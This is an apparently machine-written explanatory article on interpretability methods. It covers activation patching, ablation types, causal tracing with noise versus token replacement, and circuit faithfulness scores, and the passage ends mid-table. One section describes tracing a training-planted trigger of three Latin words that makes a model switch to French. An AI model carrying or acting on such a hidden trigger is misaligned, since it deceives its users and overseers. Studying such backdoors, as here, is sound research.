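# Testing whether interpretability findings survive a change of perturbation

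## What a perturbation does in a model analysis

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers can read every number inside the network, but this only shows which numbers tend to occur with which outputs. To learn whether a part of the network affects the output, a researcher has to change something and see what the model does differently. A perturbation is a deliberate change to the input or to an activation, a value the network computes on the way from input to output.

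A researcher can swap a word, add random noise to it, black out part of an image or overwrite an activation with zero. Researchers have not agreed on which of these to use, and different choices can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments discussed here use transformer language models. Such a model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from the current representation of the text and adds it to that representation. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block transforms the information at each token separately. After the last layer, the model produces logits,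 one raw score for every token that could come next. A higher logit means a more probable token.

Attention heads and MLP blocks add their outputs to a shared running total called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that the stream is additive, meaning each component's output is one term in a sum. A researcher can therefore replace one term and leave the others alone, which makes the experiments below practical. Many of these studies use GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

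### Activation patching

Activation patching means copying an internal activation from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with two prompts about landmarks. The procedure takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris". The researcher saves the activations.
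2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

If the patched run gives "Paris", the copied activation carried the information that separates the two landmarks. Repeating the patched run for every head or MLP block shows which components matter.

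The usual score is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −1 in the patched run. The patch has moved the score by 3 of the 8 points between the corrupted and clean runs, a recovery of about 0.38. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score.

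Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of the second prompt determines which components it can locate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a corrupted input that removes the relevant information and otherwise stays as close to the original as possible. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why with the Colosseum prompt. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates the components that track language and may miss those that recall facts. Similarly, if the two prompts are questions about which country Angela Merkel leads and which country Joe Biden leads, patching misses a component that represents "the answer is a country", however much the model depends on it, because that component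 behaves identically in both runs.

Researchers can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and the opposite direction denoising, though neither requires random noise. Denoising shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising shows which are necessary to maintain it. The two methods can identify different components. Suppose a behaviour needs both components A and B. Denoising one component at a time misses both, because restoring one leaves the other corrupted. Noising finds both, because corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough on its own, denoising finds both and noising one at a time misses both.

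### Ablation, circuits and feature attribution

Ablation means overwriting a component's activation to remove its contribution. The replacement may be zeros, an average, or the component's value on another input. The last is the same operation as noising, so *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) treats activation patching as one type of ablation. The terms "ablation" and "patching" differ mainly in whether they emphasize removing the original activation or inserting a specific replacement.

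Both techniques are used to find circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a working definition of a circuit as any small set of components and connections that, on its own, recovers most of the whole model's performance on a task. They acknowledge that this definition depends on the method, since the circuit one finds varies with how one selects connections and measures recovery.

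Feature attribution scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it contributed to the output. One way to get the score is to remove the part and measure how much the output changes. Removing a part means replacing it with a stand-in value, called the baseline, because a model cannot process an image with missing pixels.

Researchers sometimes use attribution to decide where to patch. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) used attribution scores to select tokens in two open models, then patched those tokens to test whether they carried the effect of a change in the prompt. It measured how much of the gap between the two output distributions each patch closed. Patching one set of tokens closed 11.4% of the gap in Gemma-4-E4B-it, and patching a different set closed 11.3% in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Patching both sets closed 16.2%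 and 19.3%, respectively. The high-scoring tokens therefore carried some of the effect, but patching them left more than four fifths of the gap open in each model.

### The indirect object task and the faithfulness score

Much of the evidence on perturbations comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced IOI as a test case because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference across all prompts was 3.56.

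Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before, others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and the name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers ablated all the name mover heads, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Someone who had run only that ablation could have concluded that the name mover heads hardly matter.

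To judge a proposed circuit, researchers measure its faithfulness, meaning how far it matches what the whole model does. They leave the circuit intact, perturb everything outside it, and see how much of the behaviour remains. A common form of the score, which Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, build into their software library CircuitKIT, is:

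F = (score with only the circuit intact − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

F is 1 when the circuit alone does as well as the full model, and 0 when it does only as well as the full model on the corrupted input. F sometimes falls outside this range, and a negative value means the circuit alone did worse than the full model on the corrupted input.

With everything else in the model ablated, the IOI circuit reached a logit difference of about 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model. Wang and colleagues report this as 87% of the model's performance. The formula gives the same figure if the corrupted score is zero (3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87). Zero is a sensible value when the corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names, since nothing in them favours Mary over John.

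Now suppose that the corrupted prompt swaps the roles instead, so that Mary gives the book and "John" becomes the right answer. The corrupted score would then be near −3.56. If the circuit still scored 3.10, F would come to (3.10 + 3.56) / (3.56 + 3.56), or 0.94. Nothing about the circuit has improved. The bottom of the scale has moved. (In a real experiment the circuit's own score would shift as well, because the activations replacing the rest of the model would come from different prompts.)

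### Producing a finding and testing one

In the analyses described so far, researchers perturb the input to produce a finding. They need an answer-changing perturbation, an edit that alters the correct answer, because the parts of the model that respond to the edit are then the parts that carry the answer. Researchers also perturb inputs to check whether an existing finding holds up when the prompt looks different. For that they want an answer-preserving perturbation, an edit that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Both activities go by names like "perturbation analysis", so they are easy to confuse.

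CircuitKIT keeps them apart in its code. It includes ten strategies for altering a prompt, five of which a user can select by name in a configuration file:

| Strategy | What it does to the prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Replaces a named person or place with another of the same type | Changes |
| Token swap | Replaces a content word with another of the same part of speech | Changes |
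| Role swap | Reverses who acts and who is acted on | Changes |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the prompt but keeps the answer fixed | Stays |
| Distractor | Adds a plausible but irrelevant sentence | Stays |

Patching shows little when the corrupted prompt is only a paraphrase of the clean one, because both prompts have the same answer. Suppose the clean prompt is the usual one about John, Mary and the book, and the corrupted prompt is "After John and Mary reached the office, John handed a book to". The answer is still "Mary", and the logit difference is 3.5 on the first prompt and 3.4 on the second. Patching a name mover head copies "Mary" into a run that was already going to produce "Mary", so the logit difference barely changes. The recovery formula also divides by the gap between the two runs, which is only 0.1, so a meaningless change of 0.05 would register as 50% recovery. With a role swap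 that gave logit differences of 3.5 and −3.5, the same change would register as less than 1%.

CircuitKIT guards against this mistake in two ways. It logs a warning when the two halves of a pair have no usable difference, or stops with an error on a stricter setting. It also marks F as invalid when the clean and corrupted scores are nearly equal.

A paraphrase changes many activations, and a score that measured wording would reflect some of those changes. But the analysis needs an edit that changes the quantity being scored. In most circuit studies, that quantity is a preference for the right answer over a wrong one, so in practice the edit has to change the answer.

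Even among edits that change the answer, the choice of edit affects what the experiment tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, that the altered input largely defines the task. If the edit replaces a name in an IOI prompt with a random one, they note, the experiment tests whether the model can pick the correct name over a random name, a different ability from producing the correct name unprompted. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies the idea to multiple-choice questions with two separate edits, one to the letter of the correct option and one to its content, so that the experimenters can use patching to study how the model handles each.

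To test a finding, CircuitKIT divides the circuit's patching score on the altered prompts by its score on the original ones. A ratio near 1 means the circuit explains the behaviour about as well after the edit as before. Seth and colleagues run this test with paraphrases and distractors, which should not change the score, and also with edits that change the answer. With the second kind of edit, the researcher repeats the measurement using a different method. A circuit could pass the first test and fail the second if its score holds under every rewording of the prompt but depends on one particular way of corrupting it.

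### The condition that goes missing

A finding from any of these experiments has the form "component C matters for behaviour B under perturbation P". People often drop P when they repeat the finding. The shorter claim, "component C matters for behaviour B", is much stronger because it implies that the result would have been the same under other perturbations. The central question of this subject is whether it would have been, and what to conclude if not.

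The choice of perturbation can change a circuit's score substantially. Seth and colleagues ran their toolkit on GPT-2 and the IOI task and found a circuit that scored 0.97 when they replaced the rest of the model's activations with values from the corrupted run, but 0.33 when they ablated the rest outright. Only the first score would justify saying that the circuit explains the behaviour. Miller and colleagues found that the 87% figure for the original IOI circuit was similarly sensitive, with other reasonable ways of running the ablation giving scores above 100% or below zero. They conclude that defining the best circuit for a task requires stating the ablation and the metric as well as the set of prompts.

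Changing the strength of a perturbation can matter as much as changing its kind. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) tested a simplified version of a small image classifier that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test replaced some units' values with their values on another image, in both the original and the simplified network, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same prediction. They agreed about 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and about 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee argues that these two scores measure different things, and that every such score is an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions. That seems right, so a score reported without its interventions is incomplete.

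Ordinary phrasing makes it easy to leave out the conditions under which a finding was obtained. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that researchers speak of "the IOI circuit" as though there were only one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the claim that a circuit is "a key mediator" of a behaviour with what the experiment supports, which is an effect on the evaluated prompts under the chosen ablation.

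Some evidence suggests that papers rarely state such conditions. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) had two people code 30 interpretability papers for whether they state the assumptions behind their causal claims. The coders found no paper with a section devoted to these assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the sample by hand, and the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so the count is weak evidence of how often the conditions appear deeper in a paper. It is consistent with P being absent from the part that most readers see and repeat.

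## Choosing how to corrupt the input

A patching experiment needs a corrupted run, which researchers usually create for a language model in one of two ways. Gaussian noising adds random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. Token replacement swaps those tokens for comparable ones, so the result is still an ordinary prompt. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda ran what they believed was the first systematic comparison and found that the two methods can identify different parts of the same model as important.

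### Causal tracing with noise

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gaussian noising to find out where a language model stores facts. Its method, causal tracing, is activation patching with a single prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle". For the corrupted run, the researcher adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The patched run repeats the noised run but restores one activation to its clean value, and the score is how much the probability of "Seattle" rises.

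Meng and colleagues added noise to prompts for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, had completed correctly, drawing the noise ten times for each prompt. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% in the clean run to 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, raised it by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

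Meng and colleagues then restored MLP and attention outputs separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single layer's output had very little effect. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. They concluded that MLP blocks in the early-middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

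They also checked whether the result was fragile by noising an extra token after the subject, by drawing the noise from a uniform distribution, and by drawing it from a distribution matched to real embeddings. The pattern held each time, although the effects were smaller. Noise at one standard deviation did too little damage for the method to work. But all of these corruptions are noise, so the checks could not have shown whether the result depends on using noise.

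### Token replacement on the same kind of facts

To corrupt a prompt by replacement, a researcher swaps the tokens that determine the answer for an equal number of different tokens of the same type. The new prompt should have a different answer, which serves as the wrong answer in the logit difference. The patching procedure stays the same.

Zhang and Nanda built 145 such pairs from the prompts of Meng and colleagues. One pair is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", which are both 11 tokens long in GPT-2. They used each prompt once as the clean input and once as the corrupted one. They patched the MLP outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL, five neighbouring layers at a time, and repeated the experiment on the same prompts with noise as the corruption.

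With noise, the patching effect peaked clearly around layer 16, much as in the 2022 study, but that peak hardly stood out with replacement. The noise peak was 2 to 5 times as high as the replacement peak across the window sizes tested, and the gap appeared whether the effect was scored by probability or by logit difference. The peak was also sharper under noise in GPT-2 large, a smaller model in the same family.

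Patching several layers together also raises the peak. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP layer at a time, they saw a weak peak or none under either corruption. With noise and probability as the score, restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects over the same window. The sharp localization reported in 2022 was therefore partly due to the noise and the use of a multi-layer window.

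Zhang and Nanda say they do not claim that the noise results are illusory or overly inflated. They also report the opposite pattern in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. When they patched its MLP layers on small arithmetic problems, replacing the numbers gave a sharper peak than noising them for addition and subtraction, by up to a factor of 4. The two methods nearly matched for multiplication. A reader therefore can't correct an old noise result by scaling it down by a standard amount.

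The weaker replacement peak doesn't refute the MLP account of factual recall either. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are both famous landmarks, so swapping one for the other preserves whatever the model computes about landmarks in general, while noise damages that too. This difference may explain some of the gap, though the experiment doesn't separate it from other causes.

### Which heads each method flags

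Zhang and Nanda searched GPT-2 small for attention heads involved in the indirect object task. They corrupted the second "John" in "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" by adding noise to it or replacing it with "Mary". They then patched each head in turn, averaged its effect over 500 prompts, and counted the head as detected if that effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect.

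The table lists the detected heads for each corruption, identifying each head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero. The last column gives the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of heads the two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. KL divergence measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved from that of the clean run.

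| Score | Found with both | Replacement only | Noise only | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | none | 3.0 | 0.88 |
| KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7, 11.10 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10, 3.0, 11.10 | 0.44 |

As Zhang and Nanda stress, the two methods give different lists of heads under every score, but under logit difference, the score they recommend, the lists differ by only one head. All the detected heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already mapped.

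The two corruptions disagreed more on another task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 45. One corruption added noise to the "45", and the other replaced it with "01". The resulting lists of heads, again scored by logit difference, had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.30. Four of the five heads on the replacement list had also appeared in earlier studies that used more elaborate methods. The noise list was largely different, and Zhang and Nanda describe it as extremely noisy.

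They also tried a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. Noise again gave messy results, but every combination of corruption and score identified heads 3.0 and 3.6. Earlier work had found that these two heads move the answer into place. The components that contribute most to the answer may be the most likely to survive a change of corruption, though one small model is weak evidence for that.

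### Whether noise breaks the mechanism itself

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model off-distribution, meaning it creates activations unlike those in normal use. If so, a noised run would lack the relevant information and also process the rest abnormally. They looked for signs of this in the name mover heads, which copy the answer to the output.

On clean prompts, these heads place an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When "Mary" replaces the second "John", the right answer becomes "John", and the heads attend to "John" in the same way. With noise, they place 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

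Zhang and Nanda interpret the split as evidence of disruption, but the split alone is weak evidence for this. Noise on the second "John" hides which name occurs twice, so even a name mover head that was working normally would lack the information needed to favor either name.

Zhang and Nanda's restoration experiment is harder to explain away. Where the name movers attend depends largely on the S-Inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of these heads in each corrupted run. This brought the normalized logit difference to 1.04, a full recovery, with replacement, but only to 0.49 with noise. If the missing signal had been the only damage, restoring it should have worked in both cases. They speculate that noise also corrupts other information flowing into the name movers.

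Another hint comes from head 0.10, which Wang and colleagues found helps the model notice the repeated name. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the embeddings, the head scored as hurting performance, and its usual attention from the second "John" to the first largely disappeared. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noised embedding directly. Zhang and Nanda call all of this evidence tentative, and it comes from one task in one small model.

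### Which token to corrupt

The experiment on the second "John" missed at least two of the three name movers under every combination of corruption and score. This is a serious gap because these heads write the answer. Zhang and Nanda then left the second "John" alone and corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, either replacing both with unrelated names or adding noise to them. Five of the six combinations now found all three name movers, and the sixth, replacement scored by probability, found one. However, the S-Inhibition heads no longer showed up.

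On this task, the choice of which token to corrupt had a much larger effect than the choice between noise and replacement. With logit difference as the score, noise and replacement gave identical lists of five heads. Replacing the second "John" and replacing the other two names gave lists with a Jaccard overlap of 0.33. With noise instead of replacement, the overlap was 0.30.

This happens because patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" keeps the same two names at the start of the sentence and changes which one is repeated. Replacing the other two names changes what the names are, which is the information that name movers copy. Heimersheim and Nanda set out what several such edits can trace. For a clean prompt of the form "John and Mary … John", with the answer "Mary", they include these:

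| Corrupted prompt | New answer | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | The identity of the answer and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | The identity of the answer, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | None | Whether any name repeats |

In the third row, the answer still comes second, as it does in the clean prompt. A head that only tracks position behaves identically in both runs, so patching cannot detect it. Someone using only this edit could conclude that position plays no part in the task.

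Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow edits while exploring, because they help identify what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they suggest a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. Zhang and Nanda likewise recommend trying several tokens where the task allows.

### How the corruption limits the metric

Some attention heads make the model worse at its task. GPT-2 small has two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the score of the correct name. Restoring one of them in a corrupted run should lower the score of "Mary", but a researcher can see this only if that score is not already near its minimum.

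Replacing the second "John" cuts the average probability of "Mary" from 0.48 to 0.03, so patching a head can then lower it by at most 0.03. The mean patching effect across heads was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015. A harmful head counted as detected only if its effect was below −0.027, two standard deviations below the mean, which would require reducing the probability almost to zero. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022 and was not detected.

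Noise left the probability of "Mary" at 0.13, high enough to detect the effects of both negative heads. Head 11.10 appears in the noise-only column for probability because the two corruptions lowered the probability by different amounts. Its appearance there is not evidence that noise reveals something about the mechanism that replacement hides. Logit difference has no floor at zero and detects both negative heads under either corruption. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005. Scoring by probability then found neither negative head, but scoring by logit difference could still find them.

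The same interaction affects the claim that facts are recalled at the last subject token. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP patching effects at the last subject token and divided them by the total at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noising | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Three of the four combinations favour the last token, one of them strongly. The exception is noise scored by logit difference, where the middle tokens matter more. Replacement supports the special role of the last token more strongly than noise does, although it gave the lower peak across layers.

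Logit difference can mislead too. After a replacement, the corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that any patch that simply damages the model will weaken this preference, and so raise the logit difference as if it had restored something. They advise looking at the scores of the two answers separately. A noised prompt has no wrong answer of its own, so Zhang and Nanda had to use the one from the matching replacement prompt to compute the logit difference.

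In some cases, recovery scores from different corruptions can't be compared. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a model that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in colliders. Noise at every strength tried, from 0.05 to 2 standard deviations of the data, made the model strongly confident in one class. As a result, the denominator of the recovery formula, which is the clean score minus the corrupted score, had the opposite sign under noise from the one it had under corruptions that produced realistic jets. A recovery of 0.5 under noise would therefore mean something different from a recovery of 0.5 under those corruptions.

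### Which run to patch

Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests sufficiency, and the reverse tests necessity. An example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows how the two differ within one small circuit.

A hypothetical model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" only when it receives both words, which makes this an AND arrangement. The corrupted prompt is two random words.

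- **Clean into corrupted.** Restoring the head's output gives the neuron "Nobel" but not "Peace", so "Prize" does not return. Restoring the neuron's output does bring it back. The experiment finds the neuron and misses the head.
- **Corrupted into clean.** Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion. The experiment finds everything.

In an OR arrangement, such as two heads that can each copy "Mary" to the output, the advantage reverses. Restoring either head brings "Mary" back, but corrupting only one changes nothing. Real models often contain partial OR arrangements. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect when a main component failed. At that rate, if a head normally adds 2 to the logit difference, corrupting it in the clean run would lower that difference by only 0.6, so the head would look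 less than a third as important as it is.

Zhang and Nanda patched only clean activations into corrupted runs, and left the comparison with the reverse direction to others. Noise probably causes problems in both directions. Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run combines it with corrupted activations, which may keep it from having its normal effect. Patching a corrupted activation into a clean run may disrupt the model more than removing information would.

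### Larger and newer models

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, give an example of both problems in a model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had planted a trigger during training, three Latin words that make the model switch from English to French. Kulumba and colleagues traced how the trigger works using noise, and then repeated the main measurements with what they call neutral words. For that they replaced the embedding of each trigger token with the embedding of a random common word such as "the" or "of". (Their noise also replaced the embeddings, where Meng and colleagues had added noise to them.)

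Corrupting the input with noise and with neutral words gave recoveries within about 3 percentage points of each other at layers 7, 15 and 31, and for the MLP block in the last layer. At layer 3, restoring the clean activation at the last token recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with neutral words. Kulumba and colleagues think the noise damaged the trigger positions so badly that later heads could not assemble the signal, even with the last token restored.

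Patching in the opposite direction, by copying the corrupted activation at the last token into the clean run, removed around 95% of the trigger's effect when the corruption used neutral words. When it used noise, patching removed more than 100% at every layer, so the noised activation was pushing the model away from French as well as deleting the trigger.

Kulumba and colleagues conclude that all their structural claims hold under both corruptions. That seems right for the last-layer MLP but is less clear for the early layers. A recovery of 47% at layer 3 would put the halfway point of the build-up near that layer, but they place it at layers 4 and 5. They also say that noise inflates early recovery, but their figures for layer 3 show much lower recovery under noise than under the other corruption.

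Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, made a similar comparison in three vision-language models, which take an image and text together. The models judged whether a request was safe given an image. The images came in pairs that differed in one small region, such as a traffic light that turns red, and this edit changed the correct verdict. For the comparison, the researchers added noise at three times the standard deviation to the embeddings of the whole unsafe image, then looked for the first layer at which restoring the final token brought back more than half of the original verdict.

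| Model | Pairs where noise changed the verdict | Layer with image pairs | Layer with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 9 of 28 | 44 | 45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 8 of 15 | 18 | 19 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11 of 23 | 26 | 24 |

Noise changed the verdict in at least one of three draws for only 28 of the 66 pairs. Where it did, it led to nearly the same layer as the image pairs. The effect sizes agreed less well. Restoring the edited region in earlier layers recovered an average of 0.57, 0.34 and 0.40 of the verdict in the three models with image pairs, and 0.43, 0.39 and 0.60 with noise, so the first model had the highest average with image pairs and the third had the highest with noise. Some of that difference may be due to the set-up, because the noise runs restored an unsafe verdict and the image pairs a safe one. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also patched the image pairs in both directions,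 and the resulting layers differed by at most two.

An earlier study of vision-language models, *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger disagreement. It replaced an image with one that differed in a single property, for example a goat on grass for a puppy on grass. In the models BLIP and LLaVA, these swaps pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers, whereas noise pointed only to the last MLP block. The paper takes this as a reason to distrust noise, partly because other research also finds the middle layers important. But that research includes the study by Meng and colleagues, which used noise. The paper also credits Zhang and Nanda with demonstrating that noise can produce "illusory" results, a stronger claim than Zhang and Nanda made.

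In a comparison of cruder image corruptions, results were mostly stable. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the image with random pixels, solid black or solid white before patching text activations in Qwen3-VL-4B. On questions about locations and relations, accuracy after patching varied by about one percentage point across the three corruptions. On object recognition, it was 81.9% with random pixels and 91.7% with either solid colour. The paper calls the results "robust" without addressing this gap.

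Several newer studies of factual recall extend the original result but still corrupt the input with noise, as it did. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) ran causal tracing on 17 models, with noise at three standard deviations throughout. GPT and LLaMA models showed the same early MLP effect as the original result, but in models based on Qwen, early attention contributed more than the MLP blocks. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also traced a Qwen model, but found that the primary site was in the MLPs and early attention was secondary.

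Those two results conflict on which component matters most in Qwen, although both follow the procedure of Meng and colleagues. Other methods give the 2026 paper some support, since a gradient-based score picked out the same site and disabling MLP blocks confirmed it. When Choe and colleagues froze Qwen's early attention outputs at their corrupted values, the effect barely fell, and only zeroing the outputs instead showed that attention mattered. The newer comparisons of noise with replacement concern a planted trigger and questions about images, so they do not settle whether the weak peak found with replacement in GPT-2 XL would recur for facts in a larger model.

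### When replacement is possible, and when token counts differ

Token replacement is the better default. Zhang and Nanda recommend it wherever a suitable substitute exists, and recommend noise only for tasks where there is no such substitute or the tokens don't line up. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer corrupted prompts, because a researcher can choose what to vary and hold the rest fixed. A good substitute changes the answer but belongs to the same category as the original and has the same number of tokens.

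The token count matters because patching copies activations by position. If the clean subject has three tokens and its substitute has five, every later word in the corrupted prompt sits two positions further along, so an activation saved at position 7 would be copied to the wrong word.

The simplest remedy is to discard mismatched pairs. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models handle damaged prompts, limited patching to replaced and misspelled words because deleting words or inserting distractors changes the token count. It also excluded any remaining example whose two versions differed in length. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues kept only text pairs of equal length that differed at exactly one token, which left 50, 50 and 53 of 57 pairs in their three models. The counts vary because each model divides text into tokens differently, so researchers have to repeat the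 check for each model. Discarding pairs can also bias the sample towards short, common names, so reporting how many were discarded is useful.

If too few pairs survive, there are other options:

- **Patch only where the prompts line up.** Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also used a set of image pairs whose sizes did not match. They counted positions from the end of the input, where the text was identical, and patched only there. This gives up any view of what happens at the corrupted tokens themselves.
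- **Add padding.** *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) used padding tokens to bring a prompt and the model's response to it to the same length. Padding is itself a change to the input, so the unpadded and padded prompts should first give the same answer.
- **Swap each token for a common word.** The neutral words of Kulumba and colleagues keep the token count by construction. The result is no longer an ordinary prompt, but it caused less disruption than noise in their model.
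- **Use noise.** The prompt keeps its length, so nothing needs aligning.

Anyone who chooses noise should check that it changes the model's answer, and report how often. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with noise only slightly below the usual three standard deviations, the model can recover the right completion. Adding more noise doesn't solve the problem, since Kulumba and colleagues saw degenerate text, such as repeated characters and code fragments, in 6 of 10 cases. Averaging over several draws, as Meng and colleagues did, reduces the effect of any one unusual sample. If some prompts have a substitute of matching length, also running replacement on those prompts shows whether both methods rank the same components highest.

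## Choosing what replaces a removed component

An ablation overwrites the activation of one component, or of everything outside a proposed circuit, without changing the input. Corrupting the input, by contrast, changes every activation that depends on the edited tokens. After an ablation, the residual stream that later layers read still includes a term for each removed component's output, so the researcher must choose a value for that term.

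### Five replacement values

| Ablation | What replaces the activation | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Everything the component writes | Nothing |
| Mean | The average over a set of reference inputs | Whatever varies across those inputs | Whatever is constant across them |
| Resample | The value on another input | Whatever differs between the two inputs | Whatever the two inputs share |
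| Noise | The original value plus random noise | Whatever the noise drowns out | The rest of the original value |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage to the model's output | Whatever varies across the inputs | Whatever fixed signal serves the task best |

Suppose an attention head writes a signal that the next word is a name on every prompt of the indirect object task. Zero ablation deletes that signal. Mean ablation over other prompts of the same task keeps it, because the signal is in the average too. Averaging over ordinary web text instead would remove most of it. A description of mean ablation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs used to compute the average.

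Resample ablation removes the original information and also inserts information about the other input. That input may be a random prompt from the same task or a corrupted prompt written to match the original. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate these cases. They call an ablation total if the replacement carries no information about the current input, and partial if it carries some. Zeros, means and values from random prompts are total ablations. A matched prompt gives a partial one, because it usually shares all but a few tokens with the original. Adding noise to an activation is also partial, since the original value is still there underneath. (Noise on the input embeddings, covered above, is the more common use.)

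Two implementation details also affect what an ablation removes. Researchers usually compute the mean separately at each token position. If the prompts differ in length, only a few reach the last positions, and a mean over one or two prompts almost identifies them. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. When they zero a component, they also leave the first position unchanged, because that position holds a padding token that is the same for every input, and attention heads may attend to it when nothing else in the text gives a strong signal.

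### A worked example

Suppose a model's score is the sum of two components' outputs, each with a readout weight of 1. The average is over the clean and the corrupted input.

| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the clean input | 6 | 2 |
| Output on the corrupted input | 4 | −2 |
| Average output | 5 | 0 |
| Drop in clean score under zero ablation | 6 | 2 |
| Drop under mean ablation | 1 | 2 |
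| Drop under resample ablation | 2 | 4 |

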